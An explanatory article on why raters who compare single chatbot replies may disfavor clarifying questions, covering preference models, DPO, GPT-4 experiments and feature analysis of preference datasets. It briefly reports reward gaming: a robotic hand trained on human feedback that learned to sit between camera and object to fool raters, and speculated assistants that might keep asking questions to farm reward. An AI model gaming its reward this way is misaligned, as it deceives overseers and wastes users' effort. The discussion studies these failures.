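# Why raters comparing single replies disfavor clarifying questions

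## How single replies are compared, and what a clarifying question is

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its replies. Usually, a person called a rater (or annotator or labeler) reads a conversation, sees two or more candidate replies to the user's last message, and picks the best one. This is a single-reply comparison, because the rater doesn't see how the conversation would continue after each reply. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and use them to make the preferred sort of reply more likely.

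Several research groups argue that this arrangement disadvantages clarifying questions, which are replies that ask the user for missing information. Such a question helps only after the user answers it, and the rater chooses before then.

### From a rater's choice to a changed assistant

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user's request for places to park near 72nd St, taken from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat conversations. Suppose a rater reads two replies to this request and picks one. The first reply names garages in Manhattan, and the second asks which city the user is in and how long the car will stay.

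How much the rater knows at that moment varies from project to project. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote good replies for a starting model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were mostly judging replies to other people's requests. They had to infer what the user wanted and skip any request where the task was very unclear.

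In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the rater and the user were the same person. Crowdworkers wrote their own messages, compared two replies on each turn, and chose one to continue the conversation with. They knew what they had meant, but they saw the next turn only after recording their choice.

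*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons between replies from two different models. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. The conversation before the final reply averages 3.5 turns, so a rater comparing single replies may see a long exchange, but not what happens after the reply. Wang and colleagues discarded a comparison when even the three judges who agreed most were still far apart. Together with OpenAI's rule about skipping unclear tasks, this probably reduces the number of requests that people read in different ways, which are the ones where a clarifying question would be most useful.

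None of these companies told its raters to mark questions down, so if the raters disfavored them, it was not because a written rule required it. Anthropic asked workers to credit honest attempts to get information that would help the assistant later in the conversation. Wang and colleagues told annotators that they could assume the conversation would continue, and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. OpenAI listed asking for clarification as an example of helpful behavior, at least when instructions are "too confusing", though the surviving list comes from the final evaluation of InstructGPT and not from the labeling of its training data.

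The next step turns choices into numbers. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in its standard form. Each reply has a hidden score *r*, which depends on the reply and on the conversation so far, *x*. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

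Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%.

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output one such score instead of text. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). If raters chose the Manhattan garages over the question in 70 out of 100 comparisons like this one, the best fit would score the garages about 0.85 points higher. The score doesn't record why the raters chose as they did, but it does track their choices well. Bai and colleagues found that for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted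 probabilities closely matched the observed ones.

The reward model then takes the rater's place. The assistant replies to a new request, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant toward higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, each training episode ends after one reply, so the reward model scores a clarifying question immediately and no user ever answers it.

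Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a copy of the starting model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A second copy stays frozen as a reference. For each reply, DPO divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under the frozen copy. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, is the reply's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the update is stronger the more the scores favor the rejected reply. If the rater chose the garages, each update on that pair makes the list of garages more likely and the question about the city less likely. Experiments are needed to show how far this effect spreads to other requests.

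### Kinds of reply to an underspecified request

A request is underspecified when it leaves out something that a good answer depends on. Herlihy and colleagues express this in terms of probability, calling a request underspecified if its words leave more than one user goal possible. Taken strictly, that covers nearly everything people type, so in practice they use three grades. A request can be sufficient, lack minor details but still allow a good answer, or lack something critical, which makes a good answer hard to give. They used a language model to classify 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, and it put more than 23% of them, including the parking request, in the critical grade.

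An assistant can respond to such a request in several ways. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Type of reply | What the reply does | Example for the parking request |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answer | Answers at once under one assumed reading | "Try the garages on West 72nd Street, close to Broadway." |
| Multi-reading answer | Answers several possible readings at once | "If you are in New York, try the garages near Broadway. If you mean 72nd Street in Omaha, look for a shopping center with its own lot." |
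| Clarifying question | Asks for information that settles what the request means or requires | "Which city are you in, and how long do you need to park?" |
| Follow-up question | Keeps the conversation going without changing what a good answer would be | "Are you looking forward to your day out?" |
| Refusal | Declines the request | "I'm sorry, I can't help with parking." |

Papers use different names for these types of reply. Herlihy and colleagues call an attempted answer a "direct response" and an answer that covers several readings of the request a "hedge". They also separate "clarify", which means asking up to three questions, from "interrogate", which means asking more than three. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but having one makes sense because a user who is asked ten questions will probably leave before getting an answer, even if the questions might have established exactly what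 they wanted.

Distinguishing a clarifying question from a mere follow-up takes more care. In one of Anthropic's instructions to its workers, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. A reply that calls the pets cute and asks for a fuller description is friendly, but the assistant doesn't need the description to start helping, and Anthropic told workers to treat such a reply as a fault. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build a similar test into a benchmark for clarification. Each ambiguous request comes with a list of the user's possible meanings and the variables that distinguish them, such as gender when a question about a contestant could concern a man or a woman. An assistant's question counts as useful only if it targets one of these variables, however natural it sounds.

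Linguists often define clarification differently. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for questions that check the meaning of something already said. In their example, a student claims to be the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks whether that is like a head girl. A follow-up, in their terms, takes the meaning as understood and asks for more, as when a counselor asks someone with upset colleagues whether the new job is a happy change. They mention a test in which a question that sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it is probably a clarification.

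"O.K., which city are you in?" sounds natural, so this test classes the parking question as a follow-up, even though the assistant can't answer well without knowing the city. Shaikh and colleagues' counts of clarifications therefore cover a narrower class of questions than Herlihy and colleagues have in mind. The wider sense is the relevant one for the dispute about raters, and in that sense a question is clarifying if the user's answer would change what the assistant should say next.

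Like a refusal, a clarifying question leaves the user without an answer for the moment, but unlike a refusal, it offers a way to get one. A rater who looks only at that reply could easily confuse the two. On Wang and colleagues' rating scale, for example, the top mark for correctness is reserved for replies that do everything the user asked, and the bottom mark is for replies that make no attempt at the task "for no good reason". A clarifying question hasn't done the task but has a good reason, so the annotator has to decide where it belongs on the scale.

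Replies can also mix types. An assistant might name the Manhattan garages and invite the user to correct it if the street is in another city. Whether a study counts this as an answer or a question can change its results, so each study's definitions need checking.

### The claim and its three parts

In the post that launched ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) listed guessing at the meaning of ambiguous requests among the known limitations. The company wrote that the model would ideally ask about such requests, but that its models at the time "usually guess what the user intended". It attributed another fault, wordiness, partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, but gave no cause for the guessing. This describes the 2022 system, which OpenAI has since changed a great deal.

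The same post explains how OpenAI collected comparisons for ChatGPT. Staff took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. Two later papers suggest that this kind of procedure may cause the guessing. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) show GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each answering a question about "football" as if the word could mean only one sport. They "speculate" that raters who see only one turn come to prefer complete answers that presume too much over clarifying questions, which are incomplete by nature. Herlihy and colleagues offer much the same explanation as a "conjecture", and add that raters may want different things than users do.

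The claim is that raters who compare single replies choose attempted answers over clarifying questions, even when a question would serve the user better, and that training on their choices produces assistants that guess when they should ask. This combines three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim is that raters choose answers over clarifying questions. Preference labels can show whether this is true, provided that the competing replies are of similar quality. A rater who prefers a good answer to a pointless question has not shown a bias against questions.

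Whether training passes the raters' choice on to models is a separate question. A model might, for example, ask few questions because the written examples it imitates before any comparisons begin contain hardly any. To show that the comparisons cause the effect, researchers have to measure how often a model asks questions before and after that stage of training, or train otherwise identical models on different labels.

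Neither labels nor trained models can establish that choosing the guess over the question is a mistake. Perhaps most people who ask about parking near 72nd St are in Manhattan and would rather have a quick guess that they can correct. Ta and colleagues score this trade-off by giving an assistant one point for ending up with the meaning the user had in mind and subtracting a little for every word it uses along the way and every question that does not help. By this measure, a rater who picks the guess is wrong only if the question's benefit to the user would have outweighed its drawbacks, which can be checked only by following the conversation past the reply the rater saw.

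## The argument that single-reply labels undervalue questions

Herlihy and colleagues weigh a clarifying question's benefit against its drawbacks by treating a chat as a decision problem in which the assistant can't see everything it needs to know. Their model shows how single-reply labels could undervalue questions, but it assumes that raters don't think about what would happen next in the chat, which may be false.

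### The whole conversation and the single reply

In the model, a user starts each conversation with a goal, θ, that the assistant can't observe. The user's first request, *q*, reveals some of the goal. The assistant replies, the user writes back and may reveal more, and this continues until the user stops. The finished conversation has a utility, *U*, which measures how useful it was given the goal and can also account for the effort it took. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the assistant's next reply based on the conversation so far.

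The ideal policy gives users the highest average utility over whole conversations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on raters' choices, has a different objective. In slightly simplified notation, with *a* for the assistant's replies and *o* for the user's, the two objectives are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Whole conversation:}\quad \pi^{*} &= \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,q)\sim \text{users}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[U(\theta,\,q,\,a_1,\,o_1,\,a_2,\,o_2,\ldots,\,a_n)\big]\\
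\text{Single reply:}\quad \pi^{\text{RLHF}} &= \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,q)\sim \text{raters}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[U(\theta,\,q,\,a_1)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Both lines pick the policy with the highest average utility (𝔼 stands for an average). The second line averages over the goals raters have in mind instead of the goals users have, and its utility depends on only one reply. Herlihy and colleagues treat these two differences as separate causes of poor behavior.

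The first cause is that raters aren't users. Someone judging a stranger's parking request has to guess what the stranger wants, and that guess may not match what people who send such requests usually want. A rater who lives in New York might assume 72nd Street is in Manhattan without noticing that the request is ambiguous. Herlihy and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters also like long, detailed replies more than users do, and they add that raters may give whatever feedback they think the researchers expect.

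The second cause is that raters judge a reply without seeing what it leads to. They rarely see a conversation in which the assistant asks a question and then uses the answer, because that takes several turns.

Either cause can operate without the other. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, so they largely avoided having to guess the user's goal, but they still chose before seeing the next turn. A rater who reads a stranger's finished conversation can see the consequences of a reply but still has to guess the stranger's goal. Remedies therefore have to match the cause. Double-turn preferences, for example, which raters give after the user has answered the question, are aimed mainly at the problem of choosing before seeing the next turn.

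### A worked example

To illustrate the difference between the objectives, suppose that 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. A correct answer is worth 1 to the user, and an answer to the wrong reading is worth 0. An assistant that immediately answers the likelier reading gives users an average value of 0.6.

An assistant that asks a question gives the user nothing at first. Once the user has replied, its answer is worth 0.9 on average rather than 1, because some users reply vaguely and the assistant sometimes makes mistakes anyway. Reading the question, typing a reply and waiting reduce that value by *c*. Asking is therefore better when 0.9 − *c* is more than 0.6, which means when *c* is below 0.3.

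Now suppose the split is 95 to 5. Answering at once is worth 0.95, which is more than 0.9, so it would be better than asking even if the question didn't inconvenience the user at all.

| | 60/40 split | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answer | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Question, counting that reply only | 0 | 0 |
| Question, counting the whole conversation | 0.9 − *c* | 0.9 − *c* |
| When asking is better | *c* below 0.3 | Never |

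A rater who judges only the reply on the screen compares 0.6 with 0 in one case and 0.95 with 0 in the other, and chooses the attempted answer both times. If all raters did this, the labels for the two requests would be identical, and a model trained on them couldn't learn which request needed a clarifying question.

The two causes can also combine in this example. A rater who wrongly believes that 95% of users share the first reading will reject the question even after carefully working through the whole conversation.

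Raters disagree, so suppose 80% choose the attempted answer over the clarifying question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model fits these choices best when σ(Δ) = 0.8, where Δ is the answer's score minus the question's. That gives Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so the answer scores about 1.39 points higher.

The effect of such a gap, Δ, on the assistant depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues' paper on DPO gives the mathematical optimum, at which training multiplies the odds of answering rather than asking by *e* to the power Δ/β. With β at 1, the odds rise fourfold. With β at 0.1, they rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a model that started out asking half the time would practically never ask. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a four-to-one majority among raters can still lead the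 assistant to almost always answer rather than ask.

With only two possible readings, a multi-reading answer may beat both alternatives. It is worth 1 minus a penalty for the extra reading, so it is better than asking unless that penalty exceeds 0.1 + *c*. This advantage disappears as the number of possible readings grows. In the movie requests in Herlihy and colleagues' tests, a user could want any of 21 genres, four release periods, four kinds of audience and four running times, which makes 1,344 combinations even if the user wants only one genre. Herlihy and colleagues expect single-reply training to encourage both attempted answers and multi-reading answers, because both give the user something in the first reply.

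### Whether raters look ahead

The weakest premise in this argument is that raters give a question no credit. A rater can imagine the user answering the question and give credit for the better reply that would follow. Anthropic and NVIDIA both gave their annotators instructions that broadly encouraged this.

Research on how people compare sequences of actions describes two ways a rater might judge them. In the partial-return model, the rater adds up the rewards within the segment shown and ignores everything after it. In the regret model, the rater judges how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model and illustrated the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes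 a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

Write *V*\*(*s*) for the total reward that the best possible behavior would still earn from situation *s*. When chance plays no part, a segment that starts in situation *s*₀ and ends in *s*ₙ has

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^{*}(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^{*}(s_n)\Big)$$

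Like Bradley-Terry, both models apply the logistic function σ to a difference between two segments, either in partial return or in regret. A segment is more likely to be preferred if its partial return is higher or its regret is lower. The term *V*\*(*s*ₙ) matters most for clarifying questions because it measures the return still achievable after the segment ends.

When outcomes are uncertain, the regret of an action is the expected total from the best action minus the expected total from the action taken. Suppose *c* is 0.1 in the worked example. With the 60/40 split, the best action is to ask, which is worth 0.8, so the question has a regret of 0 and the attempted answer has a regret of 0.2. With the 95/5 split, the attempted answer has a regret of 0 and the question has a regret of 0.15. Raters who followed the regret model would therefore tend to favor the question in the first case and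 the answer in the second, which is what a developer would want.

Training could then make good use of these labels. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of chat assistants train each reply as if it were a complete task and give later rewards no weight, which is an odd choice for a system meant to hold conversations. But if raters choose by regret, the reward model's score already accounts for later turns. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring reply would then do what is best for the whole conversation, and developers wouldn't have to change their code. This seriously challenges the argument as Herlihy and colleagues state it, because showing raters one reply at a time is harmful only to the extent that they fail to consider later turns.

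The direct evidence on how far people look ahead comes from a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a simple game in which they drove a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for most moves. Each worker practiced driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

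The regret model predicted these choices slightly better than the partial return model. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for blind guessing (lower is better). On average, it assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 54% for partial return. When the researchers held the difference in partial return constant, people still tended to choose the route that left the van in a better position, so they were considering more than the points displayed.

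This is weak evidence that people rating chat replies do the same. The van drivers knew the rules and the value of every outcome, while a rater judging a clarifying question has to imagine how a stranger would answer and what the assistant would do with the answer. Knox and colleagues also expect their model to fit less well where people have less expertise.

Developers might be able to teach raters to look ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried several ways of moving people toward one model or the other, mostly using the same delivery game:

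- They displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it, with about 40 people per group. Choices shifted strongly toward whichever number was on display, though a developer couldn't do this in practice without already knowing the true rewards.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people per group. This also worked for both models. When the participants then had to judge routes in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship, the partial-return training carried over and the regret training didn't, probably because the calculation had worn them out.
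- They changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly toward partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly toward regret, but the change could have been chance.

None of these experiments involved dialogue, and most of the groups were very small. But they suggest that people take the future into account to some extent without being prompted, since even untrained participants' preferences were closer to the regret model than to partial return. They also suggest that wording matters. Raters might judge a clarifying question differently if asked "Which reply is the better decision at this point?" instead of "Which reply is better?", and this would be easy to test.

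Looking ahead helps only if the rater's expectations are reasonable. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace the best possible future in the regret model with the future the rater expects, right or wrong. In their example, a robot has to reach treasure on a grid, and someone who mistakenly thinks the grid wraps around will approve of the robot walking off the wrong edge. A chat rater could make a similar mistake. If a rater expects the conversation after a question to be worth 0.5 instead of 0.9, perhaps from experience with chatbots that keep asking or misuse the answer, then the attempted answer looks better in the 60/40 case even when *c* is zero. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated outcomes, calls this kind of subjective prediction "foresight value" and contrasts it with judgments people make once they know what happened.

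Raters can reward the wrong behavior when they lack information they need. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using the judgments of people watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, because the raters couldn't distinguish this from reaching for the object. A rater who can't see how a conversation continues has a similar problem, although imagining a user's answer is much easier than seeing depth in a flat image.

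Even perfect foresight doesn't guarantee good labels, because a choice between two replies doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose the raters are the users themselves, who know what they meant. With *c* at 0.1, a question is worth 0.8 to them on average, whichever reading they had in mind. The attempted answer is worth 1 to the 60% whose meaning it matched and 0 to the other 40%. If they all choose the reply that is better for them, the attempted answer wins 60 comparisons out of 100, and a reward model scores it about 0.41 points higher. Yet the question is worth more on average, 0.8 against 0.6. Letting these raters see the rest of the conversation wouldn't change the result.

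Foresight can also create a problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when raters credit a step for where it leads and the reward model then treats that step as valuable in itself. In a small example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a rewarding goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, even a little misplaced credit for the intermediate state makes it optimal to stay there forever. Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but stayed at the top of the ladder.

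Marklund and colleagues don't discuss clarifying questions, but a similar problem could arise with them. A good answer often ends the conversation, while an assistant can always ask one more question. If a reward model scored questions highly for the answers they make possible, and developers trained an assistant to maximize its total reward over many turns, the assistant might learn to keep asking. Training on one reply at a time avoids this because the assistant has no total across turns to increase. The risk would arise if a developer switched to multi-turn training but kept the same reward model.

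### Tests on GPT-4

Herlihy and colleagues tested parts of their argument on GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Developers have replaced it several times since, so the results describe an earlier generation of assistants.

GPT-4 also graded the 600 OpenAssistant requests behind the 23% estimate and rated another 58% as lacking only minor details. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that underspecified requests are more common among ordinary users, since many OpenAssistant contributors had experience writing prompts.

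The grading was unreliable, however. The researchers checked it on 1,200 artificial requests for movies, gifts and house plants, where they knew what was missing because they had removed it. GPT-4 caught only 14% of the critically underspecified requests, and only one of the 99 about movies. Of the requests it marked as critical, only 58% belonged in that grade. Some of these errors may come from differing definitions, since the researchers called an artificial request critical if it stated no more than one of the user's requirements, and GPT-4 may have treated "a comedy" as enough to go on. Either way, the 23% figure is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

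Without special instructions, GPT-4 attempted an answer far more often than it gave any other type of reply. This held at every grade of underspecification, for both real and artificial requests. Clarifying questions and answers covering several readings of the request became more common as more information was missing, but both remained much rarer than attempted answers. A second GPT-4 classifier, more dependable than the first, sorted the replies into types. It agreed with human labels on 81% of 280 replies and recognized 29 of the 31 clarifying questions among them.

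The argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show what caused it. Herlihy and colleagues call GPT-4's default behavior "the RLHF policy", but they had no pre-RLHF copy of GPT-4 for comparison, so the behavior may have come from an earlier stage of training.

A two-step task tested whether the habit did any harm. A simulated user asked for a movie and had up to four hidden requirements: genre, release date, audience and running time. GPT-4 received no instruction, an instruction to ask about up to three important factors, or an instruction to give a separate answer for each possibility. If GPT-4 recommended movies, the conversation ended. If it asked questions, the simulated user supplied the requirements those questions covered, and GPT-4 replied again in its default manner. The score was the share of the four requirements that a recommended movie met, averaged over all the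 movies recommended.

Conversations that opened with a clarifying question scored zero after the first reply, because a question contains no answer to score, but they finished with much higher scores when the request was critically underspecified. Multi-reading answers scored lower than attempted answers, partly because the score was averaged over every movie listed. This penalizes a reply that covers many possibilities, even if the user could quickly spot the right one.

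Clarifying questions also scored lowest for burden on the user, which the researchers measured by counting the words in the first reply. Attempted answers to critically underspecified requests were the longest, padded with explanations and extra recommendations. But this count leaves out most of what *c* stands for in the worked example, because the user still has to think about the question, type an answer, wait, and read a second reply.

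Telling GPT-4 to "ask yourself whether you have sufficient information to provide a good answer" made little difference. When it was told to ask about any important missing factors and otherwise answer directly, it mostly answered clear requests and asked about unclear ones, and its recommendations for critically underspecified requests improved. So GPT-4 could ask useful questions but didn't by default. It also tended to ask too many questions, more than three, when a request was critically underspecified.

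Their last method comes closest to the whole-conversation objective. It uses records of past conversations, each with one rating for the conversation as a whole, and fits a function *Q* that predicts this rating:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \big(Q(C_{ij}, \tau_{ij}) - U_i\big)^2$$

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is conversation *i* up to the assistant's *j*-th reply, τᵢⱼ is the type of that reply (such as a question or an attempted answer), and *U*ᵢ is the final rating. Every reply gets credit for how the conversation turned out, so a question that led to a good recommendation counts as a good reply. For a new request, the system predicts the rating for each type of reply, picks the type with the highest prediction, and gives GPT-4 the matching instruction.

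In the experiment, the system estimated these values from the five most similar requests it had seen. It beat GPT-4's default at every grade, with the largest gain on critically underspecified requests, and did slightly better than the best fixed instruction. But the conditions were favorable. The ratings came from the hidden requirements, not from people. The researchers could also simulate every type of reply to every past request, whereas a real chatbot's records contain only the replies it gave.

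All the conversation results depend on a user simulator that always answers, tells the truth and never leaves. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that some real users would find the questions more trouble than they are worth. They also mention that the simulator can understate the value of questions, because it knew only four facts about what the user wanted. When GPT-4 asked about anything else, such as a favorite director, it got no useful information, though a real person could often have provided some.

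## What the choices of human raters and AI judges show

Unlike simulated users, preference datasets can show how real raters choose between a question and an answer, because every entry records two replies and which one the rater chose. But the entries don't usually mark which replies are clarifying questions, so someone has to find those first.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a general method for discovering how paired replies tend to differ and which differences are associated with winning. They applied it to seven widely used datasets. Clarifying questions came up in most of the datasets, although the researchers weren't specifically looking for such questions.

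### How the method works

An embedding model converts each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if reply A shows more of it and negative if reply B does.

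Movva and colleagues named each feature by showing GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asking what distinguished the replies. They then had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read 300 other pairs and judge which reply fitted GPT-5's description better. They dropped the feature if these judgments didn't correlate significantly with its values.

Finally, they estimated how each feature relates to the rater's choice:

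$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training picks the constants α, β and γ that best fit the recorded choices. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, the difference in reply A's chance of winning between pairs where A shows more of the feature and pairs where B does.

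Including ℓ holds length constant. Raters often like long replies and clarifying questions are usually short, so without ℓ, a question rejected for being short might appear to have been rejected for being a question. But holding length constant also somewhat understates the penalty for asking, because when a rater rejects a question for looking short next to a full answer, that choice still counts against asking in training.

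### Questions in seven datasets

The clearest result comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies to their own messages. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's win rate by 7 percentage points, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered it by 14 points. These features were active in 24% and 23% of pairs, respectively.

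Seven points is a small effect. The researchers shuffled the order of the replies, so this difference means that the reply giving advice won about 53.5% of the time and the reply asking a question about 46.5%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of about 0.14, a tenth of the gap in the earlier example where 80% of raters chose the attempted answer.

Small gaps can still matter after training. If the reward model applied the same gap to every request and training reached its optimum, the odds of answering rather than asking would be multiplied by about four, according to the DPO formula given earlier with β at 0.1.

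Anthropic's workers didn't have to guess the user's goal, and they had instructions to credit useful questions. So it's more plausible that they disliked questions because the benefit came later, or because the questions weren't very good.

The full list of features is more mixed than the main result suggests. This table lists those that involve asking the user something, with shortened descriptions.

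| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Includes specifics, such as targeted clarifying questions or concrete suggestions | +6 | 5% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4 | 8% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substantive advice | +3 | 9% |
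| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when the question is unclear | 0 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives concise advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask follow-up questions | −9 | 11% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 | 27% |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without asking clarifying questions | −3 | 25% |
| LMArena | Asks clarifying questions or adds caveats before answering | −4 | 11% |
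| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 | 11% |

Movva and colleagues write that HH-RLHF shows "a consistent dispreference for uncertainty or clarifying questions", but some of their features are evidence against this. Nine of the 24 features they describe for this dataset had no statistically significant effect, so the smaller effects may be noise. The workers may also have distinguished between kinds of question, since replies did better with targeted questions and worse with generic requests to hear more. Anthropic's instructions asked for roughly this in the example about the cat and the dog.

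Harmful requests could also raise the average for questions. HH-RLHF contains many of them, and replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points compared with refusals. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, a reply that asks why may win because it avoids giving the help, not because it seeks missing information.

In the Reddit data, a comment counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it is compared with. The 31-point advantage is large, but the feature combines being concise, being direct and not asking anything, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes. The other Reddit feature suggests that comments with follow-up questions do better. People reading a public thread are also in a different position from someone waiting for an assistant to answer.

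PRISM collected conversations about values and contentious topics with 21 language models, and its raters leaned slightly against follow-up questions. On LMArena, a site where people vote between replies from different models, the two features have small effects in opposite directions. Only seven of the 22 features for that dataset were statistically significant, so it provides little evidence of a preference either way. The Tulu 3 mixture, a collection used for training open models, has the feature closest to clarifying questions, because it specifies that information is missing or unclear. In that dataset, replies that asked won slightly more often.

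None of the 31 features for a dataset called Community Alignment concerns clarifying questions. Its creators prompted one model to write four replies expressing diverse values, and presumably nearly all of those replies attempted an answer. Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences that raters express and those that a dataset can measure. If raters never see a clarifying question, they can't choose one, and a model trained on their choices learns nothing directly about asking. So a shortage of questions among the candidate replies could produce an assistant that rarely asks, even if the raters have no bias against questions.

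Preferences for other features also vary across datasets. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare a common set of features across five datasets, with 10,000 pairs from each. The effects differed greatly in size and sometimes reversed. For example, jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A result from one group of raters therefore can't be assumed to hold for raters in general.

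### Whether the rejected questions were needed

The most serious limitation of this method for the dispute about raters is that it builds its features from the replies alone. Without the request, it can't separate questions the user needed to answer from questions that wasted their time, so the 7-point effect in HH-RLHF averages over both. Raters who always rejected pointless questions and usually welcomed necessary ones could produce the same effect if pointless questions were common enough.

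Context does seem to matter in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues used AUC, a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, to measure how well different information predicts raters' choices. Embeddings of the replies alone reached 0.647. Adding terms for how the reply relates to the request raised this to 0.674, a bigger gain than the average across their datasets.

The named features predict choices even less well. They reached an AUC of 0.587 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.789 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they capture only about 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On LMArena, they capture 93%. The features therefore miss most of what made a reply win in HH-RLHF, and the missing part may include whether a question was appropriate.

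Movva and colleagues also removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to reveal whether an answer is right. This excludes many cases where a clarifying question could help. For example, someone who asks for a script without mentioning their operating system might lose an hour if the model guesses wrong, and these results can't show how raters would judge a reply that asked which system they use.

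The feature descriptions are also approximate. The correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5-mini's judgments averaged only 0.33 across all features, including those the researchers later dropped. If the direct-advice feature mixes clean examples of answering and asking with pairs that differ in other ways, the real effect of asking could be larger than 7 points. The feature does seem to be real, though, because similar ones appeared when the researchers used a different embedding model and when they retrained from a different random starting point.

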